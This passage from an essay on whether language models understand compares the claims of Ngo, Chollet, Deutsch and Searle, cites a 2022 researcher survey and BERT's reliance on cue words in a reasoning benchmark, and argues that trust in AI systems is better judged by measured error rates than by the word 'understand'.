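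| Deutsch | Systems trained towards a fixed objective will not find a problem of their own and create a good explanation that solves it | One of them does | Whether an explanation counts if someone else chose the problem |

Ngo's claim and Chollet's can both be true. A network can represent a board and still not use it when it learns a new task, as the Othello experiments showed. When their supporters argue about whether such a network "understands" the game, they are probably disagreeing about the meaning of a word, like the people in James's squirrel story. Ngo disagrees about the facts with anyone who thinks that LLMs contain only statistics about which words follow which, and experiments that edit a model's internal activity can settle that disagreement case by case.

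Chollet's claim conflicts with the view that models already generalise as broadly as people do. Both sides could expect low scores at first on ARC-AGI-4, because its tasks are chosen to be hard for models, so it will not cleanly separate the two views. A fairer test would use new tasks not selected for being hard for models, and both sides would write down the scores they expect beforehand. Deutsch's claim conflicts with forecasts that AI systems will soon run their own research. If a model posed a problem that mathematicians took up, and the model solved it in a way that explained the answer, Deutsch would have to give up his claim or argue that people had chosen the problem.

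The 2022 survey also suggests that people disagreed about more than a word. Those who said that a text-only model could understand language were more likely to think that recent work was leading towards AGI (a correlation of 0.42, where 1 would be a perfect match) and less likely to think that practical systems would need explicit grammatical or semantic structure (−0.38). If they had only used "understand" more loosely than their colleagues, there would be little reason to expect these differences. But the correlations are moderate, and many people combined the views in other ways.

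Searle's position is harder to restate. He grants that the room gives perfect answers, and everyone can agree about the rulebook and the notes. His remaining claim might be about conscious experience, that nobody in the room is aware of what the symbols mean. Chalmers allows that some disputes involve concepts too basic to put in simpler words, and consciousness is a plausible example. In that case the dispute with Searle is about something real, but no prediction about the room's answers will resolve it.

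### Why the word still matters

One reply is that people will go on using the word "understand" to decide what to trust. Chalmers himself says that disputes about words can matter when something practical depends on them, as with "marriage" in law or "torture" in politics. According to Mitchell and Krakauer, how far machines understand our world affects how much we can trust them to drive cars, diagnose diseases and care for the elderly.

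The word "understand" creates expectations that are reasonable for people but may be wrong for machines. GPT-4 scored in the top 10 per cent on a bar exam, for example, and Chen and colleagues ask whether it has the legal understanding we would expect of a law graduate with that mark. The names of tests encourage such expectations. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task, on which BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance. In one item, the argument was that someone who stole a car at 17 should not lose the vote for life, and the model had to choose between "Grand theft auto is a felony" and "Grand theft auto is not a felony". Researchers found that words such as "not" helped to predict the right choice. When they removed these clues, BERT did no better than guessing.

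People who deny that models understand may not be cautious, either. Mishra warns that people who believe a chatbot looks up its answers in a database may trust it too much because they assume that someone has verified the facts. They can believe this without thinking that the chatbot understands anything.

Chen and colleagues imagine an AI psychiatrist that can prescribe drugs for anxiety. Two regulators could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to allow it, because only one of them thinks a psychiatrist must know what anxiety feels like. They would do better to set aside the word "understand" at first and ask how often the system misses a dangerous drug interaction, and whether it does worse with patients unlike those in its tests. Any remaining disagreement would be about what patients are owed, which no measurement of the system can settle.
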